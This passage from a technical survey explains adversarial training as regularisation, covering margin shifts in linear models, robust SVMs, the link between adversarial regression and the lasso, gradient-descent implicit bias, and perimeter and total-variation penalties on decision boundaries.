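The pressure to shrink the weights is also weaker on confidently correct examples. If ‖w‖* rises slightly while the margins stay fixed, each example's worst-case loss rises at a rate of ε times the slope at its shifted margin. For the three examples these slopes are 0.27, 0.01 and 0.99, with an average of 0.42. The worst-case term therefore penalizes the dual norm about as strongly as a separate penalty of weight 0.42ε would, though this effective weight changes as the margins change during training. Most of the current weight comes from the one misclassified example.

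Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out this difference in 2014, comparing adversarial training with ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. They described weight decay as more "worst case" than adversarial training because its penalty does not fade when the margins are large. They added that adversarial training's penalty is not guaranteed to fade either. A model that underfits never reaches large margins, and adversarial training makes its underfitting worse.

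With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the damage an adversary can do even further. Suppose the true class has weight vector (0, 0) and two wrong classes have (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Raising the first coordinate of x raises one wrong class's score and lowers the other's, so no single perturbation can raise both, but an ℓ1 penalty counts both weight vectors. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the overestimate to be larger still in deep networks, and found that weight decay needed far smaller coefficients than the ε used in adversarial training. On MNIST, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. Weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 kept training error above 5%, and smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit.

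### The adversary behind an outside penalty

An outside weight penalty is also an exact worst case, but for a different adversary. The standard support vector machine is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), plus a penalty on the norm of w. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, gave the adversary one budget c for the whole training set, to divide among the examples as it likes, so that the norms of all the perturbations add up to at most c. They proved that if no linear classifier separates the training data, then for every w and b

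worst total hinge loss = ordinary total hinge loss + c‖w‖*

The hinge loss is never steeper than slope 1, so a total budget of c can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖*. Because the data are not separable, every classifier gets at least one training example wrong or puts it exactly on the boundary. The hinge loss of that example rises at full slope, so the adversary reaches the upper limit by using the whole budget on it.

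On the three examples above, the hinge losses are 0, 0 and 5. Suppose the adversary has a pooled budget of 3ε, with ε‖w‖* still equal to 1. It can move the third example from margin −4 to −7, which raises the total loss by 3, the same increase as an outside penalty of 1 per example. Adversarial training limits each example to its own ε, so the margins become 1, 5 and −5, and the total loss rises by 1. An outside penalty is therefore the right protection against an adversary that can concentrate its whole budget on one misclassified example.

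Xu and colleagues nevertheless call separate budgets the more conservative choice. They compare a pooled budget of c with separate budgets of c for each of n examples, which total nc. If the totals are equal, the pooled budget is the more conservative choice, because an adversary can always split it evenly.

The theorem depends on the data not being separable. If a classifier puts every training example at a margin well above 1, the adversary must use part of its budget to reduce the margin to 1, where the hinge loss starts to rise, so c‖w‖* is only an upper bound on the increase in loss. This matters for kernel methods, which apply a linear classifier to transformed inputs, because the common Gaussian kernel always makes the transformed data separable. Xu and colleagues also tried to relate perturbations of the transformed inputs to perturbations of the original ones. *Comment on "Robustness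 and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gave a counterexample to their theorem on this, but the linear result does not rely on that theorem.

### Squared loss

In linear regression, y is a real number and the residual r = y − w·x is the prediction error. A perturbation can change w·x by up to ε‖w‖* in either direction, and the adversary picks the direction that makes the error larger. The worst squared error is therefore

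(|r| + ε‖w‖*)² = r² + 2ε|r|·‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*²

The gradient of r² with respect to x has dual norm 2|r|·‖w‖*, so the middle term is exactly the gradient penalty. The first-order approximation omits the last term, which equals the bound ½Cε² from the Taylor argument, with C = 2‖w‖*². With a shift of 1 and a residual of 0.5, the loss rises from 0.25 to 2.25, and the gradient penalty accounts for half of the rise. With the same shift and a residual of 0, the gradient penalty is zero, but the loss still rises from 0 to 1.

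So with the squared loss, the worst-case term does not disappear on well-fitted examples. The loss has no flat region where a small perturbation would leave it unchanged, and the adversary can move even a perfect prediction off its target.

The middle term's average over the data is 2ε‖w‖* times the mean absolute residual. If the residuals are Gaussian with mean zero, the mean absolute residual is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times the root-mean-square residual. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses the resulting closed form to follow training on Gaussian data.

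The formula resembles those of two standard methods. The lasso minimises the mean squared error plus λ‖w‖₁, and ridge regression replaces that penalty with λ‖w‖₂². Ribeiro and colleagues compared both with adversarial training on records of 442 diabetes patients, predicting disease progression from ten variables such as age, body mass index and blood pressure. As they varied the strength of the penalty, the coefficients under ℓ∞-adversarial training followed almost the same paths as under the lasso, and many were exactly zero.

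The match with the lasso is exact when all the targets are positive, every feature has mean zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Every |r| is then y − w·x, so the mean absolute residual is the mean of y, whatever w is. The middle term becomes a constant times ‖w‖₁, as in the lasso. The last term also depends only on ‖w‖₁, so the solution is a lasso solution for some λ, although there is no formula for λ in terms of ε. If the features are distributed symmetrically around zero, the equivalence holds approximately without the other conditions.

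The ℓ2 version behaves much like ridge regression until the budget gets large. Ridge coefficients shrink gradually and never all reach zero, but in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) saw all ten coefficients collapse to zero on the diabetes data at a budget of about 0.3. The 2023 paper shows that w = 0 is optimal exactly when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where the rows of X are the inputs, y is the vector of targets, and ‖·‖ is the norm that limits the perturbations.

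### Exact interpolation below a threshold

The methods differ most when there are more features than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly, and the one with the smallest norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Adversarial training reaches this solution exactly for every budget up to a positive threshold, while ridge regression and the lasso only approach such a solution as λ goes to zero.

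A single example with input 1 and target 1 shows why. Adversarial training minimises (|1 − w| + ε|w|)². Lowering w from 1 to 1 − h creates a residual of h and reduces the shift by εh. The loss therefore rises if ε < 1, so the solution stays at w = 1, and falls if ε > 1, so the solution jumps to w = 0. Ridge regression and the lasso instead shrink w gradually as λ grows, with ridge giving w = 1/(1 + λ) and the lasso giving w = 1 − λ/2 for λ up to 2.

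| ε or λ | Adversarial training | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

ε and λ have different units, so only the shapes of the columns are comparable. The ordinary squared error is flat near a perfect fit, so even a tiny weight penalty moves the solution away from it. The adversarial loss contains |r|, which has a kink at zero, so a small penalty leaves the solution at the perfect fit.

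In general, Ribeiro and colleagues proved that if the n inputs are linearly independent, the interpolator with the smallest dual norm minimises the adversarial loss if and only if

0 < ε ≤ 1/(n·‖α‖∞)

where α is the vector that maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. In the example above, α = 1 and the threshold is 1. In their simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error dropped suddenly to zero at the predicted threshold, and the threshold rose as they added features.

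The result also helps to explain when an interpolator is robust. At a perfect fit, the training loss against an adversary with budget ε is ε²‖w‖*², so the interpolator with the smallest dual norm has the lowest loss. This protects it only against attacks measured in the matching norm. If the interpolator has the smallest ℓ2 norm but the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget, the bound on the extra test error grows with the square root of the number of features.

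If the targets are noisy, a perfect fit also fits the noise, so a budget below the interpolation threshold may be too small. Ribeiro and colleagues derived a budget that guarantees a small prediction error under ℓ∞-adversarial training, and with enough data it lies above that threshold. The budget must exceed 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁, where e is the vector of noise in the targets, whereas the lasso needs a λ above 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/n. Doubling the noise doubles the λ that the lasso needs but leaves the adversarial budget unchanged, so the budget can be set without knowing the noise level. The budget stays the same because the middle term of the adversarial loss contains the mean absolute residual, which grows with the noise and strengthens the penalty. The square-root lasso, which replaces the mean squared error with its square root, has the same advantage, and *Distributionally robust linear regression through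 the lens of adversarial training* (2026) derives both methods from one family of problems.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by predicting a trait of wheat plants from their genes, replacing the unknown noise in the formula with random numbers. The resulting budget performed about as well as a lasso with λ tuned by cross-validation.

### Which norm to add

Because the penalty inside a classification loss fades, adding another outside the loss can still help. A natural choice is the dual of the norm that bounds the perturbation, which is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026) worked out when this choice is best. They added λ times the sum of |wⱼ|^r to the adversarial loss of a linear classifier, where r = 1 gives an ℓ1 penalty and r = 2 a squared ℓ2 penalty. They computed the exact test error in the limit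 where the numbers of examples and features grow in a fixed ratio.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the ℓ1 penalty beat the ℓ2 penalty when data were scarce and the attack budget was large. With one example per feature and λ tuned separately each time, the best r for an ℓr penalty fell smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget grew, so the best penalty for intermediate budgets was between ℓ1 and ℓ2.

The advantage of ℓ1 came from correctly classified inputs that lie close enough to the boundary for the adversary to flip. With independent Gaussian features of variance 1, scores typically have size ‖w‖₂, while the adversary shifts them by ε‖w‖₁. If k weights are equal in size and the rest are zero, the ratio of the shift to the typical score size is ε√k. This ratio is about 32 times as large for a classifier that uses 1,000 features equally as for one that uses a single feature. An ℓ1 penalty favours weight vectors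 with few nonzero entries, which keeps the ratio low.

Vilucchio and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs and labels that depend on a linear function of them. They cite work showing that Gaussian predictions also hold for non-Gaussian data in other learning problems, but do not prove this for their own. The structure of the data can reverse the recommendation. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds on the robust error for different kinds of data. If only a few features matter, the bounds favour ℓ1 under strong ℓ∞ attacks. If all the features matter but each input has only a few nonzero entries, they favour ℓ2 even under ℓ∞ attacks.

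### Separable data and gradient descent

If a linear classifier can get every training example right even after the perturbation, the worst-case term does not keep the weights small. For the examples with margins 2 and 6 and a shift of 1, the average worst-case loss is 0.16. Doubling w and b doubles the margins and the shift, and the loss drops to 0.06. Training can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger, so there is no best w. A separate penalty on the size of the weights would stop this growth.

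Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied the exponential loss e^(−m), which resembles the logistic loss at large margins. They found that the behaviour changes at γ, the largest budget at which some linear classifier still gets every perturbed training example right. If ε is below γ, the adversarial loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but has no finite minimiser. There is a unique minimiser when ε is above γ, and it also minimises the ordinary loss plus λ‖w‖* for some λ > 0. The connection to this penalty comes from the margin shift, which multiplies every example's loss by the same factor, e^(ε‖w‖*), so the logarithm of the adversarial objective is the logarithm of the ordinary objective plus ε‖w‖*.

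When there is no minimiser, the weights grow forever, and the classifier that training approaches depends on their direction. Many directions separate the data, and the optimiser's tendency towards one of them is its implicit bias. Without an adversary, gradient descent is known to approach the direction whose boundary has the largest Euclidean distance to the nearest training example. Li and colleagues proved that with an adversary and ε < γ it approaches the unit-length w that maximises

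(smallest margin over the training examples) − ε‖w‖*

For ℓ2 perturbations, the subtracted term is the same for every unit-length w, so adversarial training converges to the same direction as ordinary training. It can converge much faster, with error shrinking roughly like 1/√T after T steps instead of 1/ln T. But the proof uses a perturbation budget just below γ, with a gap that depends on T, and γ is unknown in practice.

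For ℓ∞ perturbations, adversarial training can change the direction that the weight vector approaches. Suppose two examples with label +1 lie at (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and the boundary passes through the origin. Ordinary training approaches the direction (0.89, 0.45), where the smaller of the two margins is 0.56. With ε = 0.25, the adversary can reduce the first example's second coordinate to zero, so a positive weight on that coordinate does not increase the example's worst-case margin. Adversarial training approaches (1, 0), which lowers the smaller margin before the attack from 0.56 to 0.50 but raises it after the attack from 0.22 to 0.25.

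This dataset comes from *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026). Li and colleagues' result required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of features. Feng and Paudice proved that gradient descent approaches the same direction for any constant step size when the adversary's budget is in ℓ∞. After t steps, the distance to this limit is at most a constant times ln ln t/ln t, and the two-example dataset shows that this rate cannot be improved in general. The formula still gives 0.19 after a million steps, while the limits of ordinary and adversarial training are only 0.46 apart on that dataset, so a real training run may stop well short of the classifier that the theory describes.

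The optimiser also matters. Tsilivis and colleagues studied steepest descent, which generalises gradient descent by measuring the size of each step in a chosen norm. On separable data with very small steps, its limit minimises a sum of that norm and a multiple of ‖w‖*, subject to every margin being at least 1. Ordinary gradient descent corresponds to ℓ2. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, corresponds to ℓ1 and so matches ℓ∞ attacks. In simulations where all the features mattered, the two optimisers generalised about equally well without perturbations. Under ℓ∞-adversarial training with few examples, the gap between training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points smaller for coordinate descent than for gradient descent. The difference disappears as ε approaches γ, where only one direction still separates the perturbed data.

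Large steps cause a further problem that ordinary training does not have. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, large steps can make the loss jump around at first, but it eventually falls steadily, and a well-chosen large step speeds up convergence. Feng and Paudice constructed datasets on which neither holds for ℓ∞-adversarial training. Each consists of a single example with one coordinate equal to 2 and a huge number of tiny coordinates, all smaller than the attack budget. The best weight on each tiny coordinate is zero, but ‖w‖₁ has a kink there, so gradient descent keeps overshooting from one side to the other. Each overshoot adds a little to ‖w‖₁, and together the overshoots can outweigh the progress on the large coordinate. For any number of steps T above a modest minimum, there is such a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever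 the step size. If training continues on that dataset, the loss goes up infinitely often. For T = 100, the construction needs 1.6 billion features. On any fixed dataset that stays separable under the attack, the loss still goes to zero, at a rate of about 1/t after t steps.

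## Adversarial training as a penalty on the decision boundary

The margin shift is exact for every perturbation budget but requires a linear score, while the gradient penalty allows nonlinear scores but requires a small budget. For the zero-one loss, there is an exact result with neither restriction, stated in terms of the decision region A rather than the score that produced it. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) points out that the small-budget results do not relate the minimisers of the penalised problem to those of the adversarial one. An exact identity between two objectives guarantees that they have the same minimisers.

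A gradient penalty is useless for this loss because the gradient is zero at almost every data point, even when the decision boundary is close.

### The identity and its proof

Call the class labelled −1 class 0. Write P₀(S) for the probability that an example belongs to class 0 and lies in the set S, and P₁(S) for the same probability with class 1. The ordinary error is then P₀(A) + P₁(outside A). Bungert and colleagues define the data-weighted perimeter of A as

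Per_ε(A) = (1/ε) · [ P₀(points outside A, less than ε from A) + P₁(points inside A, less than ε from the outside) ]

and prove that

average worst-case zero-one loss = ordinary error + ε · Per_ε(A)

The proof starts with a class-0 example x, whose worst-case loss is 1 if the ε-ball around x contains a point of A, and 0 otherwise. The ball contains such a point if x lies in A, so that the classifier gets it wrong without any attack, or if x lies outside A but less than ε away. Over all class-0 examples, the first case contributes P₀(A) and the second contributes the outer strip in the perimeter. The same argument applies to class 1 with inside and outside swapped. Adding the two classes gives the identity.

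This argument does not assume that ε is small. The data may have a density or be a finite sample, and the region can have any shape.

The factor 1/ε only gives the penalty the units of a length. A strip of width ε along a boundary of length L has area about εL, so dividing by ε gives about L. For example, suppose P₀ and P₁ each assign a region in the plane half its ordinary area. A disc of radius r > ε has an outer strip of area 2πrε + πε² and an inner strip of area 2πrε − πε². Half the sum of these areas, divided by ε, is 2πr, the circumference of the disc.

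The width of the strip depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. Under an ℓ∞ budget in the plane, the strip beside a diagonal line is √2 times as wide as the strip beside a vertical one, so for evenly spread data a diagonal boundary incurs √2 times the penalty per unit of length. For a boundary with normal vector w, the factor is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which can reach 55 for CIFAR-10 images. This is the same ratio that made dense weight vectors vulnerable in the linear case.

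### Two overlapping classes on a line

Suppose the two classes are equally frequent, class 0 is uniform on [0, 2], and class 1 is uniform on [1, 4]. The class densities, weighted by class frequency, are 1/4 and 1/6. Consider the decision regions [t, ∞), which have a single boundary point at t, and let ε = 0.25.

| Boundary t | Ordinary error | Perimeter | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.188 | 0.417 | 0.292 |
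| 2.00 | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.271 |
| 2.25 | 0.208 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 2.50 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.292 |

Without an adversary, the best boundary is at 2, where class 0 ends. Its outer strip, from 1.75 to 2, contains class-0 examples that the classifier gets right but an adversary can push across the boundary. Moving the boundary to 2.25 puts these examples out of the adversary's reach, but the classifier then mislabels the class-1 examples between 2 and 2.25. The ordinary error rises by 0.042, while the penalty ε · Per_ε falls by 0.063.

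No other region has an adversarial risk below 0.250. We can show this by pairing each class-1 point x between 1 and 2.5 with the class-0 point 1 + ⅔(x − 1). This matches probability 0.25 from class 1 with probability 0.25 from class 0, and the points in a pair are never more than 0.5 = 2ε apart. An adversary can therefore move both to their midpoint. The classifier gives the midpoint one label, which is wrong for one of the two, so every region has an adversarial risk of at least 0.25. Bungert and colleagues recall a general theorem that expresses the lowest achievable adversarial risk through an optimal matching of the two classes.

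Random noise affects the error less than an adversary does in this example, and it moves the best boundary in the opposite direction. Suppose uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25 replaces the adversary. With the boundary at 2, the error rises by only 0.016, compared with 0.104 under attack. The best boundary moves left, to 1.92, because noise blurs the sharp end of class 0. Bungert and colleagues note that the change in error need not be positive and does not act as a regulariser, since noise can also carry a misclassified example back to the correct side. Training on noisy inputs amounts to ordinary training on a blurred data distribution.

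They also describe a hybrid in which a perturbation is drawn at random and the adversary applies it only if it increases the loss, so the penalty is never negative. In the example, the penalty is 0.026 at t = 2, a quarter of the full adversary's. If the random perturbations move inputs to other data points, the penalty becomes a graph total variation, which researchers already use for clustering.

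### Isolated points, asymmetry and the role of ε

A single point has zero ordinary perimeter but a nonzero data-weighted perimeter. Adding the point 1 to the region [2.25, ∞) in the example leaves the ordinary error at 0.208, since a single point carries no probability. But every class-0 example between 0.75 and 1.25 now has a successful attack, so the adversarial risk rises from 0.250 to 0.375. The penalty therefore discourages isolated points with the wrong label as well as long boundaries.

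Probabilistically robust learning is a less demanding notion of robustness that ignores such specks. It requires the classifier to be right on all but a fraction p of the random perturbations of each example. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) showed in *It Begins with a Boundary* that the original version does not penalize a misclassified example if most of its perturbations are classified correctly. They corrected this flaw with an objective that, like the identity, adds a perimeter to the ordinary error. This perimeter counts the correctly classified examples for which more than a fraction p of the perturbations are misclassified.

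The data-weighted perimeter also differs from an ordinary one in that a region and its complement can have different perimeters. With the boundary at 2, the region [2, ∞) has perimeter 0.417, and its complement (−∞, 2) has perimeter 0.167. Switching to the complement reverses the predictions, so the class-0 examples just left of 2 are already misclassified. The ordinary error counts these examples, and the penalty leaves them out because it counts only errors that an adversary adds. The two perimeters are equal if one swaps the class labels along with the region, or if the two class densities are equal.

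The penalty is also unusual because ε appears in it twice, as its weight and as the width of the strip inside it. In standard regularisation, increasing λ gives a fixed penalty more weight, whereas increasing ε also changes the penalty itself. For example, the perimeter of the region [2.25, ∞) rises from 0.167 at ε = 0.25 to 0.292 at ε = 0.5 and 0.354 at ε = 1, because the wider strip reaches into class 0. Multiplying the ε = 0.25 penalty by four is therefore not the same as defending against ε = 1.

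In this example, the best boundary is at 2 + ε until ε reaches 1. From then on, no boundary does better than assigning everything to class 0, which has zero perimeter and an error of 0.5. Bungert and colleagues ask whether one can follow the optimal regions in general as ε grows, and say this is hard partly because the penalty changes too.

### From regions to total variation

Searching over regions is awkward because the average of two regions is not a region. The usual remedy is to search over soft classifiers instead. A soft classifier is a function u with values between 0 and 1, where u(x) is the degree to which x belongs to class 1. This requires extending the definition of perimeter from regions to functions.

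Each threshold s turns u into a region, the level set where u ≥ s. Adding up the perimeters of these regions for all s between 0 and 1 gives the total variation of u:

TV_ε(u) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of Per_ε({u ≥ s}) ds

The quantity ε · TV_ε(u) is the average, over all examples, of how far an adversary can move u(x) away from the true label. For a class-0 example x, the level set {u ≥ s} meets the ball around x but does not contain x when the threshold s lies between u(x) and the largest value of u in the ball. The length of this interval is the most that u can rise within the ball. For a class-1 example, the corresponding length is the most that u can fall.

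The relaxed problem is to minimise

E|u(x) − y| + ε · TV_ε(u)

with labels y equal to 0 or 1. Bungert and colleagues proved that this relaxation is exact: it has the same minimum as the search over regions, and almost every level set of a minimiser is an optimal region. The reason is that the objective for u is the average of the objectives for its level sets. In the example, let u be 0 below 2, 0.5 between 2 and 2.25, and 1 above 2.25. Half of its level sets are [2, ∞) and half are [2.25, ∞), so its objective is (0.271 + 0.250)/2 = 0.260. An average cannot be lower than every value that goes into it, so at least one level set is as good as u.

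The relaxed problem is also convex, meaning that the objective at a mixture of two soft classifiers is at most the same mixture of their objectives. For total variations built from level sets, convexity comes from a property of the perimeter called submodularity:

Per_ε(A ∪ B) + Per_ε(A ∩ B) ≤ Per_ε(A) + Per_ε(B)

If the ball around a class-0 example meets A ∩ B, it meets both A and B. If it meets only the union, it meets at least one of them. The ball therefore never meets more of the sets A ∪ B and A ∩ B than of the sets A and B. It meets fewer when it touches both A and B but misses their overlap. The same argument applies to class 1, using the complements of A and B. The ordinary error satisfies the corresponding relation with equality, so the adversarial risk is submodular too.

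Researchers in image processing have long used objectives of this form, an absolute error plus a total variation, to remove noise while keeping edges sharp. The objective is convex in the function u itself, but generally not in the weights of a neural network that computes u.

### Existence, largest and smallest solutions, smooth boundaries

It is not obvious that an optimal region exists, because a sequence of regions whose adversarial risk approaches the lowest possible value might consist of ever finer stripes, with no region as its limit. Some subsequence always converges in a weaker sense, with the fraction of any fixed part of the space that the regions cover approaching the average of a soft classifier over that part. For ever finer stripes of equal width, this soft classifier is the constant 0.5.

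The relaxation lets us recover a region from such a limit. Bungert and colleagues show that the total variation cannot jump upwards in the limit, so the limiting soft classifier does at least as well as the sequence, and its level sets are optimal. A final step adds or removes points that don't affect the averages but that an adversary could use. The theorem needs only mild conditions, which hold in Euclidean space for finite samples and for data with a density.

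The optimal region is usually not unique, since the classifier's labels have no effect at points no attack can reach. In the example on the line, these are the points below −0.25 and above 4.25. If A and B are both optimal, submodularity implies that the risks of A ∪ B and A ∩ B add up to at most twice the minimum. Neither risk can be below the minimum, so A ∪ B and A ∩ B are also optimal. There is therefore a largest optimal region and a smallest one, up to sets of probability zero under a suitable reference distribution.

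Neither of these two needs to have a smooth boundary. But Bungert and colleagues proved that in Euclidean space, for every ε > 0, some optimal region has a boundary that is locally the graph of a C^{1,1/3} function. Such a boundary has a tangent everywhere, so it has no corners, and its slope changes by at most a constant times r^(1/3) between two nearby points at distance r. This holds for any data distribution, even if every Bayes classifier has a ragged boundary.

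The proof uses two operations on a region A. Closing A means adding every point within ε of it and then removing every point within ε of the new outside, which fills narrow gaps. Opening A means removing first and then adding, which deletes thin spikes. The adversarial risk depends on A only through two sets: the points less than ε from A, where class-0 examples are vulnerable, and the points at least ε from the outside, where class-1 examples are safe. Closing leaves the first set unchanged and cannot shrink the second, while opening leaves the second unchanged and cannot enlarge the first. Therefore neither operation can raise the risk, nor can replacing A with any region between its opening and its closing.

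This makes it possible to choose a smooth boundary. Each boundary point of the opening touches a ball of radius ε that lies inside the opening, and each boundary point of the closing touches one that lies outside the closing. A smooth surface can run between the two boundaries where they are apart, and the balls on either side keep it from bending sharply where they meet. The exponent 1/3 comes from balancing two estimates near where the boundaries meet, and the authors do not claim that it is the best possible.

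They also show that there is a limit to how smooth the boundary can be. Suppose four examples lie at the corners of a square with side 2ε, with opposite corners in the same class. A region can protect all four, but the largest balls that can fit on both sides of its boundary everywhere have radius about 0.41ε.

The theorem guarantees that a smooth solution exists, but many ragged ones may have the same risk. The objective does not favour the smooth one, so if training produces it, that must be because of the choice of model or the optimiser.

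### Cross-entropy and other losses

The standard loss for training a network is cross-entropy, not the zero-one loss. For two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, with u = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) as the predicted probability of class 1.

For any loss, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty, defined as the difference between the two. This identity is informative when the penalty is a perimeter, as it is for the zero-one loss on regions, or a total variation, as it is for the absolute error |u − y| on soft classifiers. For cross-entropy, the penalty on a class-1 example is ln u(x) minus the lowest value of ln u in the ball, and on a class-0 example 1 − u replaces u. Bungert and colleagues describe this as similar to their total variation applied to ln u, but say that such penalties are harder to interpret in general, so they concentrated on the zero-one loss.

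Level sets of the score help with the interpretation. As an adversary lowers the score of a class-1 example from f(x) to its minimum in the ball, the loss rises by the slope of the logistic loss added up over every level s on the way. Averaged over the data, the total rise in loss is

∫ over all s of [ P₁(inner strip of {f ≥ s}) / (1 + e^s) + P₀(outer strip of {f ≥ s}) / (1 + e^(−s)) ] ds

where each strip has width ε. So adversarial training with cross-entropy does penalise boundaries, but it penalises the boundary of every level set, and the decision boundary is only the one at s = 0. There both weights are 0.5. At s = 3, the weight is 0.05 for class 1 and 0.95 for class 0, so a class-1 example costs little as long as its score stays high throughout the ball.

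In the earlier example, with score 3x₁ − x₂ and margin 0.8, the attack lowers the margin to −0.2 and raises the loss by 0.43. Of this increase, 0.32 comes as the margin falls from 0.8 to 0, before the prediction flips, and 0.11 comes as it falls from 0 to −0.2. The zero-one loss would rise by 1, all of it when the margin crosses 0.

A close link between the two penalties would still not guarantee that minimising one minimises the other. In ordinary classification, the logistic loss is a consistent surrogate for the zero-one loss, which means that if its average approaches the minimum over all score functions, so does the error rate. Consistency fails when an adversary can perturb the inputs. Suppose that two equally likely classes have the same distribution, spread over a region so small that an adversary can move any point in it to any other. The lowest possible adversarial error is then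 0.5, which any constant prediction achieves, and the lowest adversarial logistic loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, at f = 0 everywhere. If f instead alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 across the region, the adversarial logistic loss is only slightly higher, at 0.698, but the adversary can flip every correct prediction, so the adversarial error is 1. Shrinking the alternating scores towards 0 brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, while the error stays at 1.

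The same counterexample works for every convex loss that falls as the margin grows, because no score function can have an average worst-case loss below φ(0) on these data. It can fail for a bounded, non-convex loss. For example, if the loss is 1 for negative margins and falls linearly to 0 at margin 1, a constant score of 1 has an average worst-case loss of 0.5, while the tiny alternating scores have a loss of 1 and are therefore not optimal. The counterexample is extreme, since real image classes rarely coincide, but it rules out a general theorem extending the perimeter result to cross-entropy.

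Existence is easier to extend to general loss functions than consistency is. Bungert and Schmitt credit a 2025 master's thesis by Lennart Siethoff at the University of Würzburg with the existence result.

### Clean loss plus a separate penalty

The identity also suggests a different training method, which keeps cross-entropy on the clean examples and adds ε · TV_ε(u) as a separate penalty. If the clean loss were the absolute error, this would be ordinary adversarial training. With cross-entropy, it differs from standard adversarial training because the penalty measures changes in probability rather than log-probability.

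This method resembles TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. They started from the same split of the adversarial error into ordinary error and a boundary term. TRADES minimises the clean cross-entropy plus an adjustable weight times the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prediction at x and the prediction at any point in the ball. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The table compares the three penalties, without the TRADES weight, on a class-1 example when the attack lowers its predicted probability of class 1.

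| Probability before and after | Total variation | Cross-entropy rise | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 → 0.01 | 0.09 | 2.30 | 0.14 |

The second example is misclassified before the attack. Standard adversarial training gives it a larger penalty than the first, and the other two penalties are much smaller. In this respect, TRADES is closer to the perimeter, which does not count misclassified examples.

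Unlike the total variation, TRADES compares two predictions without reference to the true class, so it also penalizes perturbations that would correct a mistake. If a perturbation could raise the probability of the second example from 0.1 to 0.5, the KL divergence would be 0.37, but the change would add nothing to the total variation. TRADES also has a free weight on its penalty, whereas ε fixes the weight in the identity.

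### Several classes

With K classes, a soft classifier assigns each input a probability for every class, and the natural counterpart of the absolute error is 1 minus the probability of the true class. In *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) proved that optimal soft classifiers exist for three kinds of adversary. The first chooses a point in the open ball around each example, and the second chooses from the closed ball, which includes the surface. The third shifts the data distribution as a whole and is penalized for doing so. They solved the third problem first, showed that its solutions also solve the closed-ball problem, and then connected this to the open-ball problem.

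Whether the ball includes its surface matters because the largest loss over a closed ball can be too irregular, as a function of x, for the usual theory of integration to define its average. Earlier existence results for closed balls therefore had to allow a wider set of classifiers than usual. García Trillos and colleagues removed this requirement for both two-class and multiclass problems.

With three classes, unlike two, the best soft classifier can beat every classifier that gives definite labels. If one example of each class sits at each corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9ε, any two of the three ε-balls overlap, but no point lies in all three. A classifier with definite labels can protect an example only by assigning the correct class to its whole ball, which leaves the other two examples open to attack, so its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. A soft classifier can split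 the probability equally between the two classes in each overlap, which gives every example a worst-case loss of 1/2. The relaxation therefore has a lower minimum than the original problem, and thresholding the soft classifier cannot achieve that minimum.

### The adversary as a random walk

The total variation contains a supremum over each ball, which is hard to differentiate when several points attain it. Bungert and Schmitt removed the supremum by letting the adversary randomise.

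Their adversary chooses, for each x, a probability distribution over the points within ε of x, and draws the perturbed input x′ from it. A rule that assigns a distribution of next positions to every starting point is a random walk, here with steps of length at most ε, of which the adversary takes one. It may use separate walks for the two classes. For a continuous function u, Bungert and Schmitt proved that

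ε · TV_ε(u) = max over pairs of walks of [ class-0 average of (u(x′) − u(x)) + class-1 average of (u(x) − u(x′)) ]

where each class average is weighted by the frequency of the class. Randomising gains the adversary nothing, because an average over the ball cannot exceed the maximum in it, and a walk that always goes to the worst point attains the maximum. The benefit is mathematical: for any fixed pair of walks, the expression in brackets is linear in u.

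They write the formula using analogues of the gradient and divergence from calculus. The quotient (u(x′) − u(x))/ε acts as a gradient between two points that may be some distance apart. The corresponding divergence at each point is the probability leaving it minus the probability arriving there, divided by ε. An integration-by-parts formula connects this gradient and divergence, as it does for the ordinary ones.

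When u is continuous and the input space is compact (a closed, bounded region of Euclidean space, for example), this describes all the subgradients of the total variation, which take the place of a gradient at a kink. Each subgradient is minus the divergence of a pair of walks that attains the maximum. Suppose that u is 0.1 at a class-0 example and has two equal peaks of 0.2 in the ball around it, one on each side. Splitting the walk between the peaks in any proportion is optimal, and each split gives a different subgradient. A single attack that goes to one peak corresponds to only one of these subgradients.

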